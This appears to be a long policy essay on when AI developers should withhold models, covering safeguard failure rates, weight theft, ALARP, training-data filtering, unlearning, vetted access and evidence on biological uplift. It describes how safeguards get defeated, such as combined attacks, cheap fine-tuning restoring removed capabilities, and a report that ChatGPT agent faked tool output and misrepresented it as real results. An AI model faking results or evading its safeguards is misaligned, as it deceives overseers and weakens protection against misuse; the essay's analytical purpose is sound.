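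The 95% has to be the share of attackers stopped, not the share of requests blocked. Someone who gets past a filter on 5% of independent attempts has a better than even chance of getting past it at least once in 14 attempts. Even if testers fail 1,000 times in a row, the success rate for attacks like theirs could be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, someone who made 1,000 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers may also think of methods that the testers did not. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) attacked their own safeguards as hard as they could, but they describe the results as only a lower bound on the worst case.

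The company also needs to know whether its safeguards would still work if someone stole or published the weights. Output filters and account monitoring would not, because they run on the developer's computers. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but attackers can usually undo them with a little further training. A company that relies on such safeguards is therefore relying on its security as well. Suppose, for illustration, that a hosted model's safeguards stop 99% of attackers, but there is a 2% chance that thieves will take the weights and share them with those attackers. The chance that a given attacker gets the model's help is then

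0.98 × 1% + 2% ≈ 3%,

and about two-thirds of it comes from theft. Improving the filter further would achieve little.

A safeguard that sometimes fails may be good enough if the company notices the failure in time to respond. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic disrupted five possible attempts to use its models in ways that could support biological weapons development between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic said that intent was hard to determine, and that the state-linked actors involved "routinely evade our access controls". These cases show that monitoring catches some suspicious use, but nobody knows how many cases it missed. A company could estimate this better by having testers imitate misuse and measuring how long its reviewers take to notice.

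How quickly a company needs to notice misuse depends on the harm. Biological research has many stages and takes longer than a cyberattack, according to a TIME article that Vesti.bg published in Bulgarian. This gives the company more time to close an attacker's account, if the attacker still needs the model's help.

Finally, a company with several safeguards needs to know whether one attack would defeat them all. If two safeguards each miss 10% of attacks, only 1% get past both when their failures are independent, but 10% do when both miss the same attacks. O'Brien and colleagues combined filtered training data with circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a model's internal processing of a harmful topic. The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone supplied in a prompt, and circuit breaking made this harder. But an attack that combined two methods defeated every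 set of defences they tried. The company should measure how often the whole set fails, since multiplying the separate failure rates could make it look far safer than it is.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law requires those responsible for a risk to reduce it to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Health and Safety Executive traces this test to a 1949 case about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The court weighed the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. An owner could refuse a precaution only if that sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the risk.

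Suppose a precaution would cost £3 million and prevent harm valued at £1 million. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it, but ALARP might require it, because a cost three times the benefit is not necessarily grossly disproportionate. HSE thinks the acceptable ratio should rise with the risk, but it has no formula. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* describes the resulting bias towards safety as a precautionary approach. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which concerns major industrial accidents, applies ALARP to risks between the unacceptable and the broadly acceptable.

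ALARP works well for many AI safeguards. For example, it would clearly require a cheap filter that halves a serious risk. HSE also doesn't let a firm refuse a precaution because it can't afford it, or assume that a practice is good enough because everyone in the industry follows it. AI companies might be tempted to make both excuses.

The standard is much harder to apply when the possible loss has no clear limit. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that if a release had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity "would appear to be infinite". As in the ruin argument, no finite sacrifice could then be too great, and ALARP would require every precaution that lowered the chance at all, including not building the system. ALARP also could not rank the precautions, because one that halved the chance would still leave an infinite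 expected loss.

ALARP can ease this difficulty only if someone first puts a limit on the loss. Feakins and colleagues think it helps because a developer may go ahead once reducing the risk further would demand a grossly disproportionate sacrifice. But that judgment requires comparing the sacrifice with the value of reducing the risk, which is infinite if the loss is infinite. If we count only the roughly eight billion people now alive, the loss is finite, and a one-in-a-billion annual chance of extinction amounts to eight expected deaths a year, while a one-in-a-million chance amounts to 8,000. The answer then still depends on a probability that the company does not have.

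The same problem arises with smaller catastrophes. In the earlier calculation, withholding the model would prevent between 1 and 10,000 expected deaths a year but forgo saving 500 lives. The sacrifice is 500 times the benefit at the low end of the range and a twentieth of it at the high end. HSE notes that uncertainty is generally greatest for unlikely events with severe consequences.

HSE also counts only the firm's sacrifice, although much of the burden of withholding a model may fall on patients and researchers. If a business could not exist without a particular design, which HSE expects to be rare, the regulator asks how to make the design safer rather than forbidding it. ALARP is therefore more useful for choosing safeguards than for deciding whether to release a model at all. Safety engineers consider that more basic kind of question earlier. According to Feakins and colleagues, they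 first try to eliminate a hazard, and reduce its risk only if they cannot. For an AI developer, withholding is the closest option to elimination.

### Six forms of withholding

The table runs from the most complete form of withholding to the least.

| Form | Who goes without the capability | How to check | Useful work lost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not training the system | Everyone, including the developer | Audits of computing use | Everything the system would have done, including research on its dangers | Another developer trains a similar system |
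| Leaving hazardous data out of training | Everyone, until someone restores the data | Comparison with an unfiltered model, and attempts to restore the capability | Legitimate work in the excluded field | Someone trains the model further or supplies the missing information |
| Removing knowledge afterwards | Everyone, until someone recovers it | Attempts to recover the knowledge | Some work in neighbouring fields | The knowledge was only hidden |
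| Keeping the model internal | Everyone outside the company | Access records and security tests | Public use and most outside scrutiny | Theft, misuse by staff or harmful behaviour by the model |
| Releasing it only to vetted users | The general public | Identity checks and reviews of use | Work by people who cannot get approval | An approved user misuses it, or an unapproved one gets in |
| Hosting it without publishing weights | Nobody entirely, but outsiders cannot remove the safeguards or modify the model freely | Attacks on the safeguards, and security tests | Research on the model's internals and private use | Users get round the safeguards, or thieves take the weights |

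The company should choose the least restrictive form of withholding that deals with the weakness it has found. If its safeguards work but people could remove them if the weights were published, it can host the model and keep the weights private. If it cannot tell malicious users from legitimate ones quickly enough, it can limit access to people it has vetted. Neither measure helps if someone is likely to steal the weights. The company then has to make the weights less dangerous by leaving some data out of training, or not train the model at all.

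As Gan's model implies, a company can avoid the risk of creating a system only by not training it. That matters if the company fears what the system might do by itself, but less if the danger requires a malicious user, since the company can keep such users away from a finished model. If the company doesn't train the system, outsiders will find it hard to confirm this, and nobody will find out whether the fear was justified. The company could instead train a smaller or more specialized system and learn something from that.

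### Leaving hazardous data out of training

Developers of biological models already leave out training data as a precaution. The training data for Evo 2, an open model that can design new genomes, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Euronews (2026) reports that Evo 2's developers wanted to "preempt the use of Evo for the development of bioweapons". The developers of ESM3, a protein design model, left a large set of viral proteins out of the training data for its open version.

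Evo 2 and ESM3 are both weaker in the area excluded from their training data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Evo 2 predicts poorly how mutations affect viruses that infect humans, and that ESM3 did noticeably worse on virus-related tests. But nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done with the missing data, so its poor results do not show how much the exclusion achieved.

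In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. Leaving out the viral proteins made models of every size worse at filling in hidden parts of viral proteins but barely changed their performance on non-viral ones.

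The effect of filtering grew with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered version improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered version at predicting the effects of viral mutations, but 99% as much for non-viral proteins. This is encouraging for developers who expect to build larger models. However, most of the loss came from a single family of viruses, and some other families showed almost no change on the mutation test. A developer that looked only at the average could overestimate how much capability it had withheld.

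The withheld capability was also cheap to restore. Further training on the missing data brought the filtered models back to roughly the level of the unfiltered ones, for less than $80 in computing time even for the largest. War on the Rocks, a national-security publication, reports that users of the first Evo model put back excluded viral data within weeks of its release in 2024. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that leaving out data is not a robust safeguard by itself, and that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data. Their tests measured skill with viral proteins, so the results do not show how dangerous any of the models would be.

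Filtering has lasted better in language models. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text after removing documents about potentially dangerous biology. They tested what the models knew with harmless proxy questions. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training set. The models learned much less about the excluded topics and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of related text, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training withstood.

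This is a large improvement, but Maiwald and colleagues calculate that someone with suitable data could still undo it for less than $100 in computing time. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be the main obstacle, because the harmless test materials alone cost over $200,000 to develop. For protein models, most of the relevant data is already public. The technique may therefore be a reasonable barrier for a chatbot but a weak one for an open biological model.

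Developers can filter individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medical knowledge as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and found that removing tokens reduced the unwanted ability as much as removing documents did, with less damage to other abilities. In their largest models, token filtering slowed learning in the filtered field by a factor of 7,000, measured in compute. It may therefore let developers keep more useful material than earlier filters allowed. The National Academies warn in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) that excluding data can mean losing large amounts of it, while the most competitive models use everything available.

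To check whether withholding worked, a developer has to try to restore what was left out and then test the model again. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) does this with Evo 2, testing how well it models viral sequences and predicts mutation effects and virulence. A low score before any attempt at restoration shows what an ordinary user would get, but it doesn't show how much a capable attacker could recover.

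O'Brien and colleagues suspect that leaving out training data can keep a model from learning precise scientific knowledge, which comes from a small share of the documents, but not from developing general tendencies such as producing abusive text. A capability that relies on ordinary programming skill would be hard to remove this way without making the model much less useful.

### Limiting access to new pathogen data

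If anyone with the data can easily restore a capability, governments could restrict the data. Researchers from several American universities and Oxford proposed this in *Science* in February 2026. They want to limit public access to "a narrow band of new and sensitive pathogen data", as Newsmax quotes them, and leave most biological data open. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, an international group of more than 100 researchers endorsed data controls at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA. Newsmax mistakenly attributes the *Science* paper to that group.

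Bloomfield and colleagues, several of whom worked on the *Science* paper, set out the scheme in more detail, sorting data into five Biosecurity Data Levels. The lowest level contains the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. The highest covers data about changes that would make potentially pandemic viruses spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity. At the upper levels, approved scientists would work in a secure computing environment, as some already do with medical records. They would send in their code and take out only results that someone had checked. They could not take out models trained there on the most hazardous data.

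The proposal is designed to avoid some familiar problems with research oversight. An independent board would write clear rules for both privately funded and government-funded scientists. Researchers would be guaranteed a decision by a set deadline and could appeal to a neutral body. Governments would fund secure computing so that small laboratories could comply, and would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a serious outbreak.

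These rules would also spare developers a decision they are poorly placed to make. Jassi Pannu, one of the *Science* authors, says in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that there is no expert-backed guidance on which data pose meaningful risks, so some developers make their best guess. She does not claim to know when an AI-assisted catastrophe might happen, but she thinks trying to prevent the worst case is worthwhile anyway. This precautionary argument is easier to accept for a narrow rule about data than for withholding an entire model, because the data rule would let most research continue as before.

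The scheme's main weakness is that it covers only newly created data. It would not have stopped Maiwald and colleagues from restoring their models, because they used public sequences. It would help more if future dangerous capabilities depended on experiments that nobody has done yet. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that experimental data linking viruses' genes to their behaviour will be especially important. They acknowledge that some models predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that their levels would need revision if models could learn enough from sequences. Maiwald and colleagues' results offer some support for the proposal, since their models needed data from a viral family to model it well and did not readily learn to do so from other families.

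### Removing knowledge from a finished model

A developer may discover a dangerous capability only after training. Retraining the model without the relevant data could be very expensive, so researchers have tried to remove knowledge from finished models, a process called unlearning. The developer trains the model to do badly on the dangerous subject while preserving its other abilities.

Unlearning often leaves the knowledge in the model. O'Brien and colleagues describe existing methods as vulnerable to attack and prone to serious side effects, and Maiwald and colleagues report that a small amount of further training can restore the lost capability at negligible cost. A model that fails every question about a subject may therefore still contain the knowledge but have learned not to output it. Unlearning can be a useful extra safeguard on a hosted model, where users cannot freely retrain the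 weights, but it is a poor reason to publish the weights.

Some developers may be able to train a model so that they can remove dangerous knowledge from it later. Maiwald and colleagues describe a training technique that concentrates this knowledge in a small part of the model, which the developer can cut out before release. The public would get the reduced version and trusted users the complete one, which the developer would still have to protect from theft.

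### Restricting who can use the model

When a company keeps a model internal, its staff can continue to test it and may use it for research. This is valuable if they are trying to find out how dangerous it is. But the company is checking its own restrictions, and outsiders have little evidence of how well they work. Keeping the model internal also does nothing about dangers that arise inside the company, where employees can use the weights and the model may have access to tools and computers during tests.

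Releasing a model to vetted users lets some people outside the company benefit from it. On 16 April 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and chemistry that considerably outperformed its public models in these fields. According to Vesti.bg, OpenAI initially limited it to qualified customers with strict internal controls. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview the same month, letting government agencies and companies use it to find and fix security flaws. On 30 September, Google adopted a similar policy for Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google is withholding it from the public for now.

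OpenAI says that restricting access allows it to give vetted users more capable systems sooner. A vetted release expands access if the alternative was to release nothing, but it reduces access for everyone outside the vetted group if the alternative was a public release with good safeguards. A company that announces restrictions should therefore say which alternative it rejected and why.

Vetting can fail at the initial check or later. Vesti.bg mentions reports that unauthorised users had already gained access to Claude Mythos. A legitimate institution may also have an employee who should not be trusted with access. In two of the five cases Anthropic disclosed, researchers sought help with experiments that make dangerous viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Bettelheim and Owens quote Anthropic's conclusion that companies will need "account and institutional signals" to verify users,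 and must keep enough data to identify misuse. A company should therefore keep reviewing how approved users behave rather than treat approval as permanent.

Hosting a model for the general public withholds much less. Anyone can use it, but the company can still change the safeguards or withdraw access. Outside researchers cannot examine or modify the model, and users with confidential data may be unwilling to send it to the company's servers. O'Brien and colleagues credit open models with greater transparency and with spreading power more widely, and hosting gives up some of these benefits even if the company never refuses a user.

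All three kinds of restriction may work for only a short time. Vesti.bg cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models have trailed the best closed ones by three to seven months. If that continued, anyone could download a model as capable as GPT-Rosalind or Mythos by the end of 2026. The restrictions could lengthen the gap, because some open developers have trained their models on data from leading closed ones. Even a few months' delay could be worthwhile if defenders use it to repair software or prepare medical countermeasures, but otherwise the company has delayed the benefits for little gain.

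### What excluded researchers lose

Much of the burden of withholding falls on people who study dangerous things for good reasons. Many chatbots refuse questions about mutations that help COVID spread, which hardly affects ordinary users but hinders some researchers. James Diggans, who is responsible for biosecurity at the DNA-synthesis company Twist Bioscience, told TIME that he found this frustrating but thought it was the right decision. His view deserves some weight because the refusals affect him too, although he works in biosecurity and may be more sympathetic to restrictions than other biologists.

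Access to restricted systems is also likely to be unequal. Steph Batalis of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research centre, says legitimate researchers are harder to define outside American institutions. A scientist at a small foreign university may have a good reason to use GPT-Rosalind but no easy way to prove it. The *Science* paper says governments should make sure that biosecurity rules do not exclude researchers from poorer institutions and countries.

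Vetting delays even applicants who eventually succeed. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, the US National Institutes of Health committees that control access to people's genetic data can take months to consider a request. Scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary or obscure. Appealing is difficult or impossible. AI companies could easily repeat these mistakes, particularly if nobody outside the company can review a refusal.

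In 2019 Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, argued that precaution slows the development of beneficial AI. Their argument is strongest against refusing to train general-purpose systems, which gives up every benefit to avoid a danger that may concern only a few uses. It is weaker against leaving a narrow set of data out of training, because the experiments with language and protein models trained on filtered data found little or no damage to unrelated abilities. Most users would presumably notice no difference.

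A virologist, though, may want the model mainly for the excluded field. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could host a filtered model and connect it to a database of the missing information only for users it trusts. This would work because filtered models can still use facts supplied to them, an ability that attackers can also exploit. The company would still have to vet people, but anyone it refused by mistake would lose access to one subject rather than the entire model. It could also publish how many applicants it refuses and how long the rest wait, which would give critics such as Castro and McLaughlin something to measure.

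## Worked case: biological uplift

An AI system could help a novice make and use an existing type of biological weapon, or help trained scientists develop a new one. These dangers need separate tests. A novice lacks ordinary laboratory skills, which a chatbot might be able to teach. Experts have those skills and would need knowledge or judgement that few specialists possess.

Anthropic makes the same distinction in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling catastrophic risks. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of these rules, a model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and deploy chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. CB-1 covers known weapons, and CB-2 covers novel ones. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that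 a model now reaches CB-2 if it could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon.

### Skill and intent as barriers

Sceptics point out that biological attacks are rare. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet its deadliest biological attack in modern times is still the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. Few people have the intent, the skill and the equipment to carry out an attack. If the main barriers are intent and practical skill rather than knowledge, a chatbot that explains biology well may add little risk.

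Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that AI will enable malicious people of average talent to carry out biological attacks, and that sooner or later one of them will. This worry is consistent with the rarity of such attacks. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million wants to cause a deadly epidemic, that one in 10,000 has the skill, and that the two are unrelated. On average, fewer than one of the world's eight billion people would have both. If AI raised the share of people with the skill to one in 100, about 80 people would have both. The calculation exaggerates the danger if people who want to kill prefer simpler weapons, as most apparently do.

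Groups have occasionally had both the intent to kill many people and the skill to make a weapon. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made sarin, a nerve agent, and killed 14 people on the Tokyo subway. David Manheim, who founded a research group on catastrophic risks, told Transformer that the cult had not worked out where and how to release it. Otherwise it could have killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands. This supports the sceptics' view that practical problems stop attackers. But AI systems may be good at planning and logistics, and most tests of biological uplift concentrate on laboratory work.

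### What a laboratory trial found

Researchers can test the skill barrier directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They worked alone in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions during the summer of 2025, attempting five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Seventy-seven of them could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

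The main measure was whether a participant completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. The largest was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps within the tasks, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

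In the DNA assembly task, the models frequently recommended incorrect sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show how to perform the physical steps. Heavy AI users did no better at growing cells than light users. As the weeks passed, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

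OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports a similar view from experts who tested a model from the same period. Seven biosafety and biosecurity specialists each spent three to five hours with a version of ChatGPT agent that did not refuse dangerous requests. They thought inexperienced users would still need laboratory skills and critical judgement, and that the model's mistakes could waste months of work and thousands of dollars even for semi-experienced people. They were more worried about a resourceful novice who was willing to persist.

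### Evidence about later models and expert users

Later models have scored higher on some tests of biological knowledge. SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates biological risks from AI, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its public release in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the model a score of about 61% on practical virology questions, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. That was about three percentage points higher than the score of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's previous flagship. The newer model also did slightly better on questions about human pathogens but worse on two other biology tests. SecureBio found no distinct step change in biological capability.

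These scores are weak evidence of what a novice could do in a laboratory. Models had already beaten experts on written virology tests when Hong and colleagues ran their trial, but the novices who used models in the trial still struggled.

SecureBio's tests are more informative about the barrier between chatbots and specialised biological software. According to Transformer, people would need such software to create dangerous novel organisms, but it is hard to use without training. In July 2025, SecureBio asked ChatGPT agent to use one of these tools. The agent could not install or run it, so it wrote substitute programs and misrepresented their output as real results. GPT-6.2 Astra, by contrast, could rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers describing them, and some of its versions outperformed the originals. This might be very useful to an expert team without a programmer.

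Anthropic has tested experts working with its models, and the blogger thezvi quotes results for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In two research scenarios, 27 of 32 participants said that without the model they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model made subtle, pervasive errors of judgement, such as overestimating the novelty of minor variations on existing work.

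Both dangers can now go through the same test of plausibility as the blackout scenario.

| Link | Novices and known weapons | Experts and novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives accurate technical help | Observed in written tests | Observed for literature review and computing, but not for judging which ideas would work |
| The help leads to success in the laboratory | Observed, but modest and uncertain with mid-2025 models | Assumed |
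| Someone who wants to cause mass deaths uses it | Supported by analogy with Aum Shinrikyo | Weakly supported by suspicious use of Claude |
| The weapon kills very many people | Supported by analogy with natural epidemics | Supported by the same analogy, though nobody knows how a new agent would behave |

The suspicious use comes from cases Anthropic disclosed in September 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that the people Anthropic blocked were scientists, so they had skills that most would-be attackers lack.

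Uplift for novices passes the plausibility test because every link in the causal chain has some support specific to it. Uplift for experts passes only in part, because models already speed up expert work but nobody has shown that they can replace the rare specialist a weapons team would need. That is enough to justify further experiments, safeguards and perhaps a short delay, but not yet enough to justify withholding a model indefinitely.

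### Why the trial leaves the risk unquantified

The trial was too small to show that AI does not help novices, because so few people in either group completed the core sequence. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete it, but only 6.6% and 5.2% did. At the completion rate they observed, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12.3%.

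Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about a quarter to AI more than doubling it. The model gives an 86% probability that AI helped at all. This analysis deserves less weight than the main comparison, because the researchers chose it after seeing how few people had finished.

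The interval still makes a tenfold increase very unlikely, which is evidence against the idea that a mid-2025 chatbot could turn a beginner into a competent virologist.

The trial does not put the same limit on a model from late 2026. The models in the trial failed partly by recommending the wrong sequences and materials, and later models may stop making such mistakes. Novices are also getting more practice with AI, and new tools may automate some of the work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The trial's laboratory was fully equipped, which an attacker's might not be, but a determined attacker could work for longer than eight weeks and ask other people for help.

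Even with a precise measurement of uplift, the company could not calculate how much risk its model adds. The top of the trial's interval is about 3.5 times the bottom. In the forecasting survey by Parry and colleagues, the upper quartile for the annual risk of a human-caused outbreak was 200 times the lower quartile. Uplift multiplies that underlying risk, so the added risk would remain uncertain by a factor of hundreds. For novices, the risk is therefore still unquantifiable for the purpose of withholding, though part of the uncertainty is avoidable. A developer that relies on this uncertainty should help pay for a larger trial with current models.

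Expert uplift is harder to measure. There are very few world-leading specialists, and it would be unsafe to have them build a real weapon as a test. Participants' statements that they could not have finished without the model are opinions, and there is no comparison group to check them against. MCNAIR reviewed Anthropic's evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1 as an outside party and found that the company relied heavily on labor-intensive tests. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May 2026. The risk from expert uplift is also unquantifiable, and in this case a bigger budget would probably not change that soon.

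### How bad and how permanent the harm would be

Novice uplift meets the condition for catastrophic and irreversible harm when it concerns agents that spread from person to person. Transformer cites estimates that smallpox killed five to eight million Aztecs in 1519 and 1520. A modern health service would presumably keep deaths much lower, and governments can prepare vaccines and drugs for diseases they already know, but a deliberate epidemic could still kill more than 100,000 people. The case is weaker for agents that are not contagious. The anthrax letters, for example, were terrible but well short of a catastrophe.

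Expert uplift meets the condition more clearly. Nobody could stockpile a vaccine against a new agent, and the worst outcome has no obvious upper limit. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), of the University of California, Berkeley, note in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that physical defences against biological attacks are often slower and more expensive to develop than software patches. They suggest that companies may need to set a firm limit earlier for biological weapons than for cyberattacks.

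The two dangers therefore come out differently. The evidence is better for novice uplift, while the worst case is worse for expert uplift.

### Acting before anyone confirms the danger

Anthropic had to act on this sort of evidence in May 2025. It released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), without having determined whether the model needed them. Its policy required stronger protections unless the company had determined that a model was far enough below a capability threshold. According to a summary of the model's *System card*, Anthropic had run uplift trials, expert testing and written virology tasks but still could not rule out the level of uplift that required ASL-3.

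This rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, much as the Wingspread statement does. But a company that cannot meet the burden must add protections rather than withhold the model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had begun work on the new standard before any released model required it. Without that preparation, Anthropic might have had to choose in May between releasing Opus 4 with inadequate safeguards and delaying it.

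ASL-3 has two parts. The first uses classifiers to check what users ask and what the model answers, and to block material that would help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic designed the classifiers mainly to stop attackers from extracting long chains of useful instructions, and did not try to block every commonly available fact. The second part protects the model's weights with more than 100 security controls. One of them limits how fast data can leave the company's secure systems, so that a thief would have trouble copying the large weights file unnoticed.

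Two months later, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run programs. Its policy rates a system's biological capability as "High" if the system can give a novice meaningful help in creating severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this but would treat it as High as a precaution. In tests, ChatGPT agent was the best of OpenAI's models at finding errors in laboratory procedures, though it scored below the median expert. It did no better than earlier models on a virology test.

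OpenAI's reason was that its recent models had each improved a little and were already close to the threshold. This is a good reason to act early, because several small improvements could together cross the threshold, and a company that compares each model only with the last one may never see an improvement large enough to make it stop. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the safeguards included refusals and a system that flagged risky requests for expert review. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same precautionary treatment soon afterwards.

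*Risky Business*, by NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for classifying the system as High without definitive evidence. The forum post *ChatGPT Agent* complained that OpenAI had not said whether the security controls for a High model were in place, and that outsiders could hardly check such a claim. Anthropic published more about how it would prevent theft, although it designed ASL-3 to resist sophisticated criminals and other non-state attackers, not the most capable governments.

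### What Anthropic found in 2026

By 2026, the evidence on novices had become stronger. *CB Threat Models* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April, had probably crossed the CB-1 threshold. Anthropic later treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2, and gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same protections. It did this even though no novice has demonstrated the capability by making a weapon. Anthropic judged that a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5, gave limited uplift to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons.

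CB-2 has been a closer call. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, it judged that the model had not crossed the threshold, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. In November, it decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold either. Thezvi agrees with that decision but wants to know how high the scores would have to be to change it. Without an answer, each model can be slightly better than the last and still fall below the threshold, which is the problem OpenAI tried to avoid in 2025.

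Anthropic has also changed the definition of CB-2, which used to refer to helping moderately resourced teams with expert support and now refers to replacing world-leading specialists. According to ConductAtlas, the company calls this a clarification. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an "updated threshold" for novel weapons among the changes to its policy. The new definition looks harder to meet, since a model could save an expert team weeks of work without replacing anyone on it. It is also more precise, which should make disagreements easier to settle. But a company that redefines a threshold while its models are approaching it should expect outsiders to ask whether the models had already crossed the old one.

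### How much uplift is too much

Raman and colleagues propose numbers. They would regard a model as an intolerable risk if it did any of the following at any relevant stage of an attack:

- raised the chance that an attempted attack would succeed by at least 25 percentage points;
- raised the accuracy or completeness of an attack plan by at least 25 percentage points;
- closed half the gap between a non-expert and a human expert, if this was an improvement of at least 10 percentage points.

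They draw the line at a "substantial" increase in risk, before it becomes "severe", to leave a margin of safety. Their example of a severe increase is a model that brings a non-expert up to expert level. They want this margin because tests may miss part of what a model can do, users may get round its safeguards, and other people may improve an open model after its release. For some thresholds, they would ignore safeguards when measuring the risk.

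A limit of 25 percentage points is too high if it applies to the chance that a whole attack succeeds. In the earlier illustrative calculation, each attempt had at most a 1% chance of success. A model that raised this to 25% would be just within the limit, but ten attempts a year would then produce two or three successful attacks. The company in that example could accept only one every 200 years. The limit makes more sense for a single stage of an attack, where the starting chance is higher.

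The trial by Hong and colleagues shows how the threshold would work in practice. On the core sequence, the AI group did slightly worse than the internet group, so the result was far below the threshold. On the cell-culture task, the AI group did better by 13.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about −2 to 29 points by a rough calculation from the published counts. The estimate is below the 25-point threshold, but the top of the interval is above it. Raman and colleagues say that a developer could compare either figure with the threshold, and that an interval overlapping it should lead to a larger study. A precautionary developer would use the top of the interval, at least until it had run that study.

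They also do not let benefits offset a risk once it is intolerable. This is easy to accept for expert help with novel weapons, but harder for a general rise in laboratory skill, because skills such as growing cells are also used to make medicines.

### Whether safeguards were the right choice

Developers have mostly released these models with safeguards and restricted the most sensitive uses, rather than withholding them entirely. Anthropic's latest release is typical. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, but it blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to the less capable Opus 5. Organisations can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards, through a verification programme for the life sciences.

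For novice uplift, releasing a model with safeguards is a reasonable alternative to withholding it. Gardiner's conditions for maximin do not hold for a whole general-purpose model, because the gains in medicine and other work are too large to ignore. Steel's efficiency requirement favours safeguards that protect well enough. Most novices in the trial failed even after eight weeks of help, so a novice attacker would probably need a model's assistance for a long time, which would give the company many chances to notice the misuse. Withholding one model would also achieve little when similar ones are available, and SecureBio's chart of virology scores puts Claude Opus 5.5 alongside GPT-6.2 Astra.

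The argument about similar models has a limit, because small increases in risk can add up. Raman and colleagues worry about this especially with open models. A company that treats a model as CB-1 should not publish its weights, because users could then remove the safeguards on which the case for release depends.

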